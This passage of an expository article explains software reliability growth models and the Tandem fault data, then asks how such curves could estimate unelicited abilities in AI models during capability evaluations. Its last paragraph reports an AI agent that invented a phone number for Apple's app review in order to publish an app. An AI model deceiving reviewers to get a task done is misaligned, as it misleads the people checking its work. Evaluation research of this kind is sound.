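# Software reliability growth models and the optimal time to stop testing

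## Faults, failures and the curve of discoveries

A software reliability growth model is a curve that engineers fit to the record of faults found while testing a program. They use it to estimate how many faults remain and to judge when testing can stop. Researchers have proposed dozens of these models since the early 1970s, most of them for a team that has found, say, 100 faults, is finding new ones more slowly than before, and must decide whether to ship the program now or test it for another month.

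Testing for longer and releasing early can both be expensive. Van Pul's *A General Introduction to Software Reliability* points out that testing can take more than a third of total development time, and a competitor may release the same product in the meantime. But an unreliable product sells badly and damages the firm's reputation. The team cannot test every input, because for any nontrivial program the possible inputs outnumber the tests anyone could run by many orders of magnitude, and a single bit of input may separate a run that works from one that fails. Musa and Ackerman (1989) concluded in *Quantifying Software Validation* that testing is guesswork unless it is treated as a statistical problem, in which the tests are a sample and the team wants to know what the sample missed.

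### The record of a test

A *fault* is a defect in a program that can cause wrong behaviour. A *failure* is one instance of that behaviour. A fault exists whether or not anyone runs the program, and a single fault can produce hundreds of failures, so a count of failures can badly overstate the number of faults. At Tandem Computers, testers filed a report for each problem they met, and about 30 to 40 per cent of those reports described a known fault or no fault at all.

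Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, published Tandem's weekly figures for several releases, counting each distinct fault once and keeping only the two most severe classes. For confidentiality he rescaled the data so that the first release came to exactly 100 faults in 10,000 hours of testing. Its twenty weeks, in blocks of four, look like this:

| End of week | Test hours so far | Distinct faults so far | New faults in the block | New faults per 1,000 hours |
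|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,893 | 33 | 33 | 17.4 |
| 8 | 4,422 | 58 | 25 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 7,083 | 86 | 28 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 8,564 | 98 | 12 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 1.4 |

Plotting the third column against the second gives the *discovery curve*, which shows the cumulative number of distinct faults found against testing effort. *Effort*, written t, is the amount of testing done, in whatever unit a model uses. Here the unit is hours of program execution. The choice of unit matters because the amount of testing varies from week to week. Tandem's testers ran 796 hours in week 9 and 404 in week 13. If effort were measured in calendar weeks, a week with little testing would look the same as a week in which faults were hard to find.

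The observed curve is a staircase, with a step at each discovery. A model represents the expected number of discoveries by effort t as a smooth curve, the *mean value function* m(t). The slope of m(t) is the *failure intensity*, the expected number of new discoveries per unit of effort. The last column of the table gives rough estimates of the failure intensity. They are uneven, rising slightly in the third block before dropping.

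*Residual faults* are those still undiscovered when testing stops. The Tandem team found no new faults in weeks 19 and 20, but 34 more came to light over the following year, a quarter of the eventual total of 134. The simplest of the standard curves, fitted to the twenty weeks of data, had predicted 33. That was remarkably close, but it would be unwise to rely on such accuracy, because the same method predicted 64 residual faults for the next release and only 8 appeared. Some faults in that release may have gone unnoticed because very few customers used it.

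A team could aim for a low number of residual faults or for a low failure intensity. Meeting one target does not ensure meeting the other, because a program may contain many faults that almost never cause failures, or a few that cause them daily. Wood worked with the number of faults because he saw no good way to convert testing time into customer usage time. Musa and Ackerman preferred to set a target intensity and test until the program met it. Their approach needs an *operational profile*, the frequencies with which different kinds of input occur in real use, so that testers can choose test cases in the same proportions.

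### Random discoveries at a changing rate

Nobody can predict which test will reveal the next fault, so the models treat discoveries as random events. They usually use a Poisson process, which describes events that arrive one at a time and unpredictably. Musa and Ackerman compare software failures to phone calls reaching a switchboard, or to the taxis that break down in a city each day. In the basic version, the expected rate is constant, and the number of events in one period does not affect the number in the next. A finished program fails roughly this way if nobody repairs it and people keep using it in the same way.

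A program under test does not, because repairs keep lowering the rate. A *nonhomogeneous Poisson process* keeps the independence between separate stretches but lets the expected rate change as testing goes on. Suppose testing runs from effort t₁ to effort t₂, and write μ for the number of discoveries expected in between, μ = m(t₂) − m(t₁). The probability of exactly k discoveries is then

P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

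where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! = 1).

In weeks 17 and 18 of the Tandem project, the team ran 718 hours of tests and found two faults. In weeks 19 and 20 it ran another 718 hours and found none. If the expected number had stayed at two, the chance of finding none would have been e^(−2), or about one in seven, so two weeks without a new fault are compatible with no slowdown in discoveries. This is one reason to fit a curve to the whole record instead of waiting for a period with no new faults.

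The numbers of faults found in different weeks are independent if the starting number of faults is a Poisson random quantity and testers find each fault independently of the others. An unusually productive week leaves fewer faults to find, but it is also a sign that the program had more faults to begin with, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the starting number were known, only the first effect would remain, and a productive week would lower the number expected in the next. The assumption that faults do not interfere with each other's discovery is more doubtful. Wood found it reasonable at Tandem except where some part of the code had reached the testers in a poor state, because tests of that part could produce far more than their share of faults.

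### Where the models came from

Reliability theory predates most software. It developed largely around hardware, and in the 1950s around the unreliable vacuum tube, according to Cusick (2019) in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*. It dealt mainly with physical breakdown, in which components age and a repair replaces a worn part with another that will also wear out. Software does not wear out. It fails because of design mistakes, and a proper repair removes the mistake permanently. Hardware theory usually assumed a process whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. As Lyu (2002) explains in *Software Reliability Theory*, that assumption does not fit a product that becomes more reliable as people test it.

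Hardware and software reliability overlap. Hardware has design faults too, such as the division error that led to mass recalls of Intel's Pentium chip in 1994. Lyu traces a forerunner of the software models to Northrop Aircraft, where in 1956 engineers modelled complex systems whose reliability improved as they corrected the design. The hardware theory of wear did not carry over to software.

At a NATO conference in 1968, two speakers complained that software lacked any measure and that a customer had to buy it "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". They wanted experiments whose number could be increased until they gave the required confidence. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued at the same meeting that testing was a very inefficient way to convince oneself that a program was correct, and that quality had to come from the design.

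Cusick credits Hudson with a first reliability model in 1967. The oldest model still commonly cited is Jelinski and Moranda's (1972), from *Software reliability Research*. They assumed that every remaining fault contributes equally to the failure rate, so each repair lowers the rate by the same amount. At the time, modellers measured testing in calendar time. Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, replaced this with execution time, the time the processor spends running the program, arguing that a program cannot fail when it is not running. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, described failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. Wood later fitted their simple curve at Tandem.

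### From faults to abilities

People who test AI models now also have to decide when to stop. They often want to know the most a model can do, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network. Asking it one plain question isn't enough, because the result depends heavily on how the tester sets the model to work. *Capability elicitation* means trying to get an AI model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

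The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, does this routinely. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Testers may also use a scaffold, software that guides the model through a task step by step. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computation would.

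Weak elicitation can therefore be badly misleading. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an evaluation in which GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, was tested on buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers exploit. It exploited 5 per cent of them in the first evaluation. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites a similar finding from the evaluation group METR that, on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

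Barnett and Thiergart conclude that test results give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure is only weak evidence that the ability is missing, since no principled method exists for telling whether the elicitation could have been better.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that models could spend on each task. About 8 per cent of the institute's narrower cybersecurity tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million. If the curve of success against budget is still rising when the tests end, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, however,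 every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computation helped most where a model could check its own work.

Budgets of this size are a reason to stop early, and evaluators have begun to write explicit rules for doing so. The software package in AISI's *Optimal stopping* ends a series of runs when the estimate of a model's score is precise enough or stops changing. In trials it cut the planned runs by 57 to 97 per cent without affecting the scores. But it addresses a narrower question than the one Barnett and Thiergart raise. A model that fails every time under a poor prompt will produce a stable score close to zero. The package requires more runs when success is that rare, which guards against missing an occasional success, but more runs with the same poor prompt reveal little about how the model would perform with a better one.

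That hidden remainder is *unelicited ability*, meaning what a model could do under some feasible method but has not yet shown in testing. It is similar enough to the residual faults in a program that evaluators might borrow the software engineers' method. They would record each distinct ability when it first appears, plot the total against effort, fit a curve and estimate how many remain to be found. The correspondence would run as follows, leaving aside for now the problem of how to count abilities.

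| Software testing | Capability elicitation |
|---|---|
| Fault | Ability |
| Failure: one occasion on which a fault acts | Success: one run in which the model shows the ability |
| Test hours | Elicitation effort, such as attempts, tokens or staff time |
| Discovery curve of distinct faults | Discovery curve of distinct abilities |
| Residual faults | Unelicited ability |

The most visible difference is that engineers remove a fault once they have found it, whereas an ability that testers have found stays in the model. This difference alone does not rule out the curve. Software modellers already had to deal with late repairs, and van Pul notes that faults need not be repaired immediately as long as one counts repeated failures from the same fault only once. If testers likewise count each ability only once, the curve could flatten in the same way.

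A flat curve of discoveries would mean something different for an AI model than for a program. When a program's curve flattens, the faults found have been removed and failures have become rarer, whereas an AI model with a flat curve can still do everything it did on the first day of testing. Software users face the residual faults and any that the repairs introduced, so an estimate of what remains covers most of the trouble ahead. People who use or misuse an AI model get the abilities the testers found as well as those they missed, and the estimate covers only the latter.

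## The Goel–Okumoto and Musa models

Jelinski and Moranda's model of 1972 rests on the simplest assumption anyone could make about a program's faults, which is that they are all alike. The program starts with N of them, and testing exposes each one at the same rate φ per hour, whatever has happened to the others. With all N present, failures arrive at the rate Nφ. The first repair lowers the rate to (N − 1)φ, and after i − 1 repairs it stands at

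λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

The rate is constant between repairs, so the wait for the i-th fault averages 1/λᵢ hours. If N is 133 and φ is 0.00014 per hour, which are roughly the values that fit Tandem's first release, testers should expect to wait about 54 hours for the first fault. With 33 faults left, the expected wait for the next one is about 220 hours. The last fault takes a further 7,200 hours on average, compared with 10,000 hours for Tandem's entire test.

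Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, found it implausible that every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Even when a team knows a repair has worked, it does not know whether the fault would have caused many failures or few. In almost every set of failure data they analysed, the model overestimated the program's reliability. They attributed much of this to the usual method of estimating N and φ, so the result is only partial evidence against the assumption. But they expected similar problems in the later models by Musa and by Goel and Okumoto, which they regarded as having the same basis.

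### The Goel–Okumoto curve

Goel and Okumoto kept the idea that faults are alike but described the expected course of discovery directly. Write a for the expected total number of faults, of which a − m(t) should remain after effort t. The model assumes that the number found in a short further stretch of testing, Δt, is proportional to what remains:

m(t + Δt) − m(t) = b · (a − m(t)) · Δt

Dividing by Δt and letting it shrink towards zero turns this into a statement about the slope, which is the failure intensity:

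dm/dt = b(a − m(t))

The number of faults remaining therefore starts at a and shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, like a radioactive sample. The only function that does this is a · e^(−bt). Subtracting it from a gives the number found, and taking the slope gives the intensity λ(t):

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

λ(t) = ab · e^(−bt)

The curve rises steeply at first and flattens towards a ceiling at a. The constant b is the rate at which testers find each fault, so the intensity halves with every ln 2 / b (about 0.693 / b) units of effort.

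Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions lead to the same curve. A fault that testing exposes at rate φ is still hidden after effort t with probability e^(−φt), so out of N such faults the testers should have found N(1 − e^(−φt)). The models differ in the randomness around the curve. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, N is fixed but unknown, and the intensity drops by a step at each repair. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the total is itself random, with an average of a, and the intensity falls smoothly. According to *E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering*, nobody could tell the two models apart from a single data set. A project has only one total, so its data cannot show whether that total could have been different.

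The derivation is short because it assumes a great deal. Wood went through the assumptions behind models of this kind and compared them with what Tandem's testers and programmers actually did:

| Assumption | Practice at Tandem |
|---|---|
| Programmers repair each fault as soon as testers find it | Repairs took time, and an unrepaired fault could stop tests from reaching others |
| Repairs add no new faults | Some did, and the retest of repaired code was usually less thorough than the original test |
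| Nobody adds code during the test | New code arrived throughout, in repairs and in new features |
| Only the group testing the product reports faults | Other groups reported them too, and it was unclear how to count their hours |
| Every hour of testing is worth the same | Tests of unusual cases sometimes found more per hour, and reruns to check repairs probably found less |
| Tests resemble customers' use | Customers had too many configurations to imitate, and some of their systems were too large to reproduce |

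Practice broke every assumption in the table to some degree. The combined effect is hard to work out because the violations bias the estimates in different directions. With new code, testers keep finding faults, which makes the curve straighter and tends to raise the estimated total. Reruns use up hours without finding much, which flattens the curve early and tends to lower the estimate. Wood thought that small violations were probably too minor to distinguish from the noise in the data, and recommended trying the models to see what worked for a given style of development. Testers who are still learning a program may find faults slowly at first, and a separate family of S-shaped curves allows for that.

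Imperfect repair is a greater concern where a failure could kill someone. Most growth models treat repairs as perfect or average out the occasional setback. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much harm a single bad repair could do. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

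### Execution time

Musa's basic execution-time model has the same shape as the Goel–Okumoto curve. He wrote it in terms of the initial failure intensity, λ₀, and the total number of failures expected in unlimited time, ν₀, counting repeated failures from an unrepaired fault only once:

m(t) = ν₀(1 − e^(−λ₀t/ν₀))

Setting a = ν₀ and b = λ₀/ν₀ recovers the earlier formula. Musa added a strict rule about what t means and a way to estimate b before testing starts. *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, by Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, describes his b as the product of two numbers. The first is the processor's average instruction rate divided by the number of instructions in the program, which is roughly how many times per second the processor could run through the program. The second, the fault exposure ratio, converts these passes into failures per fault. A team can get its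 starting values from an earlier release or from similar software, and Musa and Ackerman accept averages of published data if it has neither.

The variable t must be execution time. If testers draw their inputs in the same proportions as real use, each hour of processor time puts the program under about the same stress, whereas the stress can vary from one calendar week to the next. However, the results depend on the speed of the processor, and testers may be unable to measure execution time directly on a large system. Musa and Ackerman suggested working out the average processor time per command and then counting commands.

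Managers still need a date, so Musa added a separate calculation that converts processor hours into working days, given the staff and machines available. In one example, a program had failed 98 times in 11 processor hours, out of an estimated total of 105 failures. It would most likely need another 4.9 processor hours of testing, or about 3.3 days. The upper 95 per cent limit was 10.2 hours, or 9.5 days.

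The Tandem study tested the choice of clock on real projects. Wood followed a subset of products through four major releases, from the day the developers handed the software to the quality assurance group until that group approved it for shipment. He rescaled all four in the same way, so they remain comparable with each other:

| Release | Weeks of testing | Test hours | Faults found in testing | Faults found in the following year |
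|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,000 | 100 | 34 |
| 2 | 19 | 10,272 | 120 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 5,053 | 61 | 20 |
| 4 | 19 | 11,305 | 42 | 9 |

The data are weekly because testers sometimes filed their reports together at the end of the week. Wood refitted the Goel–Okumoto curve as each week's figures came in, measuring effort in execution hours, calendar weeks and the number of test cases run. He wanted a forecast that was stable and close to the number of faults later found in the field. He wrote that if a model predicts 50 remaining faults one week and 200 the next, no one will believe either figure. His rule of thumb was that the estimated total should change by no more than 10 per cent from week to week.

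For Release 4 the choice of clock made an enormous difference:

| End of week | Test hours so far | Faults so far | Estimated total, by execution time | Estimated total, by calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10,560 | 39 | 48 | 457 |
| 16 | 11,008 | 39 | 48 | 178 |
| 17 | 11,237 | 41 | 50 | 125 |
| 18 | 11,243 | 42 | 51 | 101 |
| 19 | 11,305 | 42 | 52 | 85 |

The eventual count, including the first year of use, was 51 faults. The calendar-time fit gave no estimate before week 15, probably because the weekly counts were too steady to show where the total would level off. The testers had found 29 faults by week 10 and 38 by week 14, or about 2.7 a week. The slowdown was clear when measured against test hours, with 29 faults in the first 6,003 hours and only 9 in the next 4,061. Testing was very uneven, with 1,618 hours in week 11 and 6 in week 18.

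Counting test cases did not work well either. For Release 3, its estimates fell from 204 to 132 over the last four weeks, while the eventual count was 81. Tandem ran many simple automated tests early on, which added many cases but did not stress the software much. Execution time did better on that release, but its estimates were also slow to settle, falling from 107 to 84 over the same weeks.

Measuring execution time also required judgement. In Release 4 the test groups were out of step, and groups that were not testing the chosen products reported a large share of the faults. Wood therefore added some of those groups' hours to the total. He made the adjustment during testing, before he saw the field results, but another analyst might have added different hours. Calendar time can also be suitable. In *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, Wagner and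 Fischer (2016) had no execution times for two Siemens field trials and used calendar time instead, reasoning that usage had been constant.

### Unequal faults and the logarithmic curve

The equal-rate assumption is false, sometimes by a wide margin. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of the design errors that customers had reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, gives the rate as less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. He applies it to a third of the reports rather than a third of the faults, and infers that testing can at best find the faults behind two-thirds of the failures. The inference looks wrong, because faults this rare could hardly account for a third of all failures. A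 thousand of them together would make one machine fail about once every five years. They came to light only because IBM had many customers. Across 5,000 machines running continuously, each such fault would cause an error about once a year.

According to *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026), a post on the software engineering data blog Shape of Code, Nagel and Skrivan traced each of the coding mistakes in a set of test programs. One mistake caused around 80 per cent of the incorrect outputs and another caused 16 per cent. At Siemens, Wagner and Fischer ranked faults by failure rate and found that each rate was roughly a fixed fraction of the one before, between 0.92 and 0.96 depending on the project. At 0.96 the hundredth fault causes failures about 57 times less often than the first, and at 0.92 nearly 4,000 times less often.

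When faults differ like this, testers tend to find the large ones first. Each later repair then removes a smaller fault than the last, and the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini illustrated the effect with a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of execution time, the system's estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. A further 23,000 units of testing more than doubled that, to 617, but another 45,000 less than doubled it, to 1,054. Under the Goel–Okumoto curve, equal stretches of testing should multiply the mean time by equal factors. The estimates came from a fitted growth model and so partly reflect its assumptions, but Littlewood and Strigini reported seeing the same diminishing returns consistently in their work.

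Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, built the diminishing returns into the formula. In the basic model each discovery lowers the intensity by the same amount. In theirs, each lowers it by the same proportion:

λ = λ₀ · e^(−θm)

With θ = 0.02, for example, every fault found cuts the intensity by about 2 per cent of its current value. Since λ is the slope of m(t), this is again an equation for the curve, and solving it from m(0) = 0 gives

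m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

λ(t) = λ₀ / (λ₀θt + 1)

This curve is logarithmic, so it rises ever more slowly but without limit, and the model has no finite total number of faults. Once testing is well advanced, each doubling of effort reveals about ln 2 / θ more faults. Musa and Ackerman recommended the model particularly for programs with a very uneven operational profile. Users run the common operations constantly, so faults in them surface early, while faults in the rare operations can stay hidden for years.

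The Siemens pattern gives nearly the same result. If testers found the faults strictly in order of rate, each discovery would reduce the failure intensity to between 0.92 and 0.96 of its previous value. This is the Musa–Okumoto assumption with θ between about 0.04 and 0.08.

No real program has infinitely many faults, but Wood defended the assumption on the grounds that programmers rewrite the code long before anyone has found every fault, so the curve may fit for as long as the product lasts. A model with a finite total, N, can also produce a long tail. Gokhale and colleagues describe one by Littlewood that gives each fault its own rate, drawn at random from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The average rate among the faults still hidden after effort t is α/(β + t), where the constants α and β describe the initial spread of rates. This average falls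 as testing goes on because testing tends to find the faults with the highest rates first.

Assuming unequal rates is more realistic than assuming equal ones, but it did not guarantee a better forecast at Tandem. Wood tried a related model, the Pareto, which also assumes unequal rates and a finite total. At the end of testing on Release 1, it predicted a total of 462, while the Goel–Okumoto model predicted 133. The eventual count was 134.

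### The effort needed to reach a target

Suppose the intensity is now λP and the team wants to bring it down to λF. Each curve gives the extra effort required and the number of faults the team will find on the way, which matters because programmers have to repair them:

| | Goel–Okumoto and Musa basic | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort | (1/b) ln(λP/λF) | (1/θ)(1/λF − 1/λP) |
| Extra faults | (λP − λF)/b | (1/θ) ln(λP/λF) |

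In the exponential model (the left-hand column), the effort depends only on the ratio of the two intensities, so going from 8 faults per 1,000 hours to 4 takes as long as going from 2 to 1. In the logarithmic model, each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

Tandem's first release shows how much can hang on this. Its testers found 100 faults in 10,000 hours, and Wood's fitted total was 133. The exponential curve that passes through that point must satisfy

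100 = 133(1 − e^(−10,000b))

so e^(−10,000b) is 33/133, or about 0.248, and b is about 0.00014 per hour. The present intensity is b times the 33 faults remaining, or 4.6 per 1,000 hours.

Now take a logarithmic curve with θ = 0.02, a value chosen for illustration, and make it pass through the same point. This requires ln(200λ₀ + 1) to equal 2, which makes λ₀ about 0.032 per hour and the present intensity 4.3 per 1,000 hours. A team could not distinguish 4.6 from 4.3 by looking at its recent results. Further out, the two curves part company:

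| Test hours | Faults actually found | Exponential curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,422 | 58 | 61 | 67 |
| 7,083 | 86 | 83 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20,000 | – | 125 | 131 |
| 50,000 | – | 133 | 175 |
| 100,000 | – | 133 | 209 |

The exponential curve predicts that halving the failure intensity would take about 5,000 more hours of testing, during which the team would find 16 or 17 faults. The logarithmic curve predicts about 11,600 hours and 35 faults. A tenfold reduction would take about 16,500 hours under the exponential curve, which might be a reasonable extension to a test programme. Under the logarithmic curve it would take about 104,000 hours, ten times as long as the test so far.

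The exponential curve fits the early weeks somewhat better, since the logarithmic one runs well above the 58 faults found by 4,422 hours. Customers and internal users brought the count to 134 within a year, which is almost exactly the exponential ceiling, but the logarithmic curve also reaches 134, at about 21,300 hours. The field results therefore can't decide between the curves without a way to convert a year of customer use into hours of testing, which Wood lacked. For some releases, he found that the few faults reported after the first year were roughly offset by open reports that proved to be duplicates or mistakes. That is some evidence of a real plateau, although customers may simply have been moving on to newer releases.

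Wood had the same difficulty when he fitted the logarithmic model. It predicts no finite total to compare with the field count, so he had to choose a time at which to evaluate it. He chose the time by which the Goel–Okumoto model predicted that 90 per cent of the residual faults would be found, and the logarithmic model's prediction at that time was 160 faults. He suspected that the logarithmic model had done relatively well because of this artificial procedure.

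A team deciding when to stop testing can plan much more safely for a failure intensity close to the present one than for a far lower one. The two curves give similar forecasts of new faults over the next few thousand hours, but a plan to cut the intensity tenfold depends mostly on which curve the team has chosen, and the data in hand may provide little basis for that choice.

### The same curves for abilities

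Some of the assumptions that failed at Tandem cause no trouble when evaluators count the abilities of an AI model. The evaluators make no repairs that could go wrong, and they can keep the model unchanged throughout the test. An ability that testing brings out at rate b has probability e^(−bt) of remaining unseen after effort t, whether or not anyone has removed the others.

The assumption of equal rates is harder to defend, because a model may show one ability in reply to the first plain question and another only with a good scaffold and the kind of budget that some of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tasks required. When rates vary this much, the logarithmic curve seems a more natural starting point. Evaluators could use it to forecast how many new abilities the next 10 million tokens would reveal. But the curve has no upper limit, so they could not calculate how many abilities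 remain unelicited by subtracting the number found from a total.

They would also need a measure of testing time. Tokens are the closest equivalent to execution time, since a model cannot show an ability while it is not generating anything. But a token count omits the weeks that staff spend writing a better scaffold, which may achieve more than any number of repeated attempts with the old one. Staff hours would include that work, but they would have the same problem that Tandem had with calendar weeks, because an hour in which the model makes thousands of attempts would count the same as an hour in which it makes none.

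## What counts as a discovery when the thing tested is an ability

A software team can usually tell whether two failures come from the same fault by checking whether a single repair stops both. Nobody repairs an ability, so evaluators have no such check, and many of their results don't look like separate events. Suppose a model scores 61 per cent on a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 64 with a better prompt, and 66 when it may try each task several times. These results could count as three discoveries, one, or none. The growth models require a count, so someone has to choose a rule for turning results into events, and the meaning of the total *a* depends on that rule. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles to applying reliability methods to AI, and the same problem arises with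 abilities.

### Tasks solved for the first time

The simplest rule is to count a discovery whenever the model solves a task for the first time. The total a is then the number of tasks in the suite that the model would eventually solve with the present method and unlimited attempts. Evaluators know that a cannot exceed the size of the suite, whereas software engineers have no such limit on the number of faults.

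If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The average of this chance over the suite is the *coverage*. If p were small and the same for every task, coverage would follow the Goel–Okumoto curve almost exactly, because (1 − p)^n is then close to e^(−pn). But tasks differ in difficulty, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that coverage then rises more slowly than the average success rate would suggest, towards a ceiling of one minus the share of tasks with p = 0.

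Many more tasks can remain unsolved when success rates vary than when every task has the same rate, even if the average is equal. Suppose the success rates of 100 tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share still unsolved after n attempts at each is 1/(n + 1), so on average 10 tasks remain after 9 attempts and 1 remains after 99. If every task had a success rate of one half, the expected number left after 9 attempts would be about 0.2.

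*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes success rates across tasks as a smooth distribution plus a separate group of tasks that the model cannot solve. Here *a* is the number of tasks with a success rate above zero. After a few thousand attempts, a task with a success rate of one in a million looks the same as an impossible one, so the estimate of *a* depends on an assumption about success rates too low to observe.

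The number of tasks counted as solved also depends on the method. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), further training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while reducing the share of tasks it solves within 256 attempts. Evaluators who tested the model before and after such training, and counted a task if either version solved it, could get a larger total than from either version alone.

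A curve may also flatten because the suite has no unsolved tasks left. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether models with perfect scores on a set of easy tasks could still be told apart. AI judges compared pairs of transcripts, all from correctly solved tasks, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict performance on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that used only the scores, so the models still differed in ways that the number of solved tasks did not show.

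### Scores that cross a threshold

Where tasks have graded scores, evaluators can count a discovery each time a task's score first reaches a fixed threshold. The total a becomes the number of tasks on which the model could ever reach it. In the following invented example, a model attempts eight tasks, and the table gives its best score so far on each:

| Attempts per task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Tasks at 50 or more | Tasks at 70 or more |
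|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 | 55 | 58 | 51 | 44 | 53 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 | 71 | 66 | 69 | 63 | 57 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 74 | 81 | 72 | 68 | 69 | 39 | 27 | 6 | 4 |

Discovery seems to be over with the threshold at 50 but is speeding up with it at 70, so an evaluator could use the same results to argue for stopping or continuing testing.

Splitting tasks has a similar effect. If evaluators scored three stages of each of the first six tasks separately, a count of 6 could become 18. Splitting easy tasks adds early discoveries and makes the later curve look flatter by comparison, while splitting hard tasks keeps the curve rising for longer. None of this changes what the model can do. Evaluators can limit the problem by fixing the tasks and thresholds before testing, and by preferring thresholds that matter outside the test, such as whether an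 attack gains access.

### New best scores

Counting a discovery each time the model beats its previous best score avoids having to choose a threshold and suits scores that rise gradually. But the resulting curve is almost useless for estimating how much ability remains to be discovered.

Suppose a team runs the same task with the same prompt again and again, so that the scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and suppose there are no ties. The first score is automatically a record. The second beats it with probability one half. The hundredth is a record only if it is the best of the hundred, and since the best score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, the probability is 1/100. The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore

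1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The argument does not depend on the distribution of scores, so it holds whether or not the scores have a ceiling. The table compares scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 with scores that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 and no upper limit.

| Attempts | Expected records, either case | Logarithmic curve | Expected best score, limit of 100 | Expected best score, no limit |
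|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 90.9 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 99.0 | 51.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 99.9 | 74.9 |

The third column is the Musa–Okumoto curve with θ = 1 and λ₀ = 1.78, and it matches the expected number of records to the first decimal place. The fit would be just as good for any score without ties, so it isn't evidence that a team has found the right model. In the first case, testing reveals almost nothing new after 100 attempts, while in the second, every tenfold increase in attempts adds another 23 points.

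In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, Glick checked the theory against monthly rainfall in Vancouver. The theory predicts 4.76 records in 65 years. He counted record highs and lows for each month, reading the years both forwards and backwards, and found an average of 4.77. He also showed that if a team doubles its number of attempts, the chance of seeing no new record is one half. A long wait for a new best is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached its limit. Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that the expected wait for the next record is infinite, because very long waits are just common enough to make the average diverge.

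*Sequences of expected record values* (2019) states that a sequence of records ends only if the highest possible score has a positive probability of occurring. A test marked in whole points out of 50 can produce at most 51 records, and fewer if the first attempt scores above zero. But the count then depends on how finely the examiners mark.

Records are more useful as a sign that something has changed. Glick reports that 100 draws from a fixed distribution have a less than 5 per cent chance of producing ten or more records, so a team that sees this many has reason to think its set-up is improving. Krug notes that if scores drift upward at a steady pace, the rate of new records settles at a constant instead of falling towards zero.

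The best score can also be misleading. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a high percentile, around the 98th, instead of the maximum score, because maximum scores tend to rise with the number of draws even when nothing else changes. Noise adds a further bias when testers choose among alternatives. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) used at most ten runs to pick the model that appeared best of 21 for each question, and found that this could inflate accuracy by up to 8.7 per cent. A team that picks the best of 21 prompts in the same way should expect a similar bias, because some will have won by luck.

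### New kinds of behaviour

An evaluator could instead read what the model did and record each kind of behaviour when it first appears. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to publish a simple app on Apple's App Store. It succeeded, and in the logs was a phone number it had invented for Apple's review process. A list of tasks written in advance would probably not have included inventing a phone number.

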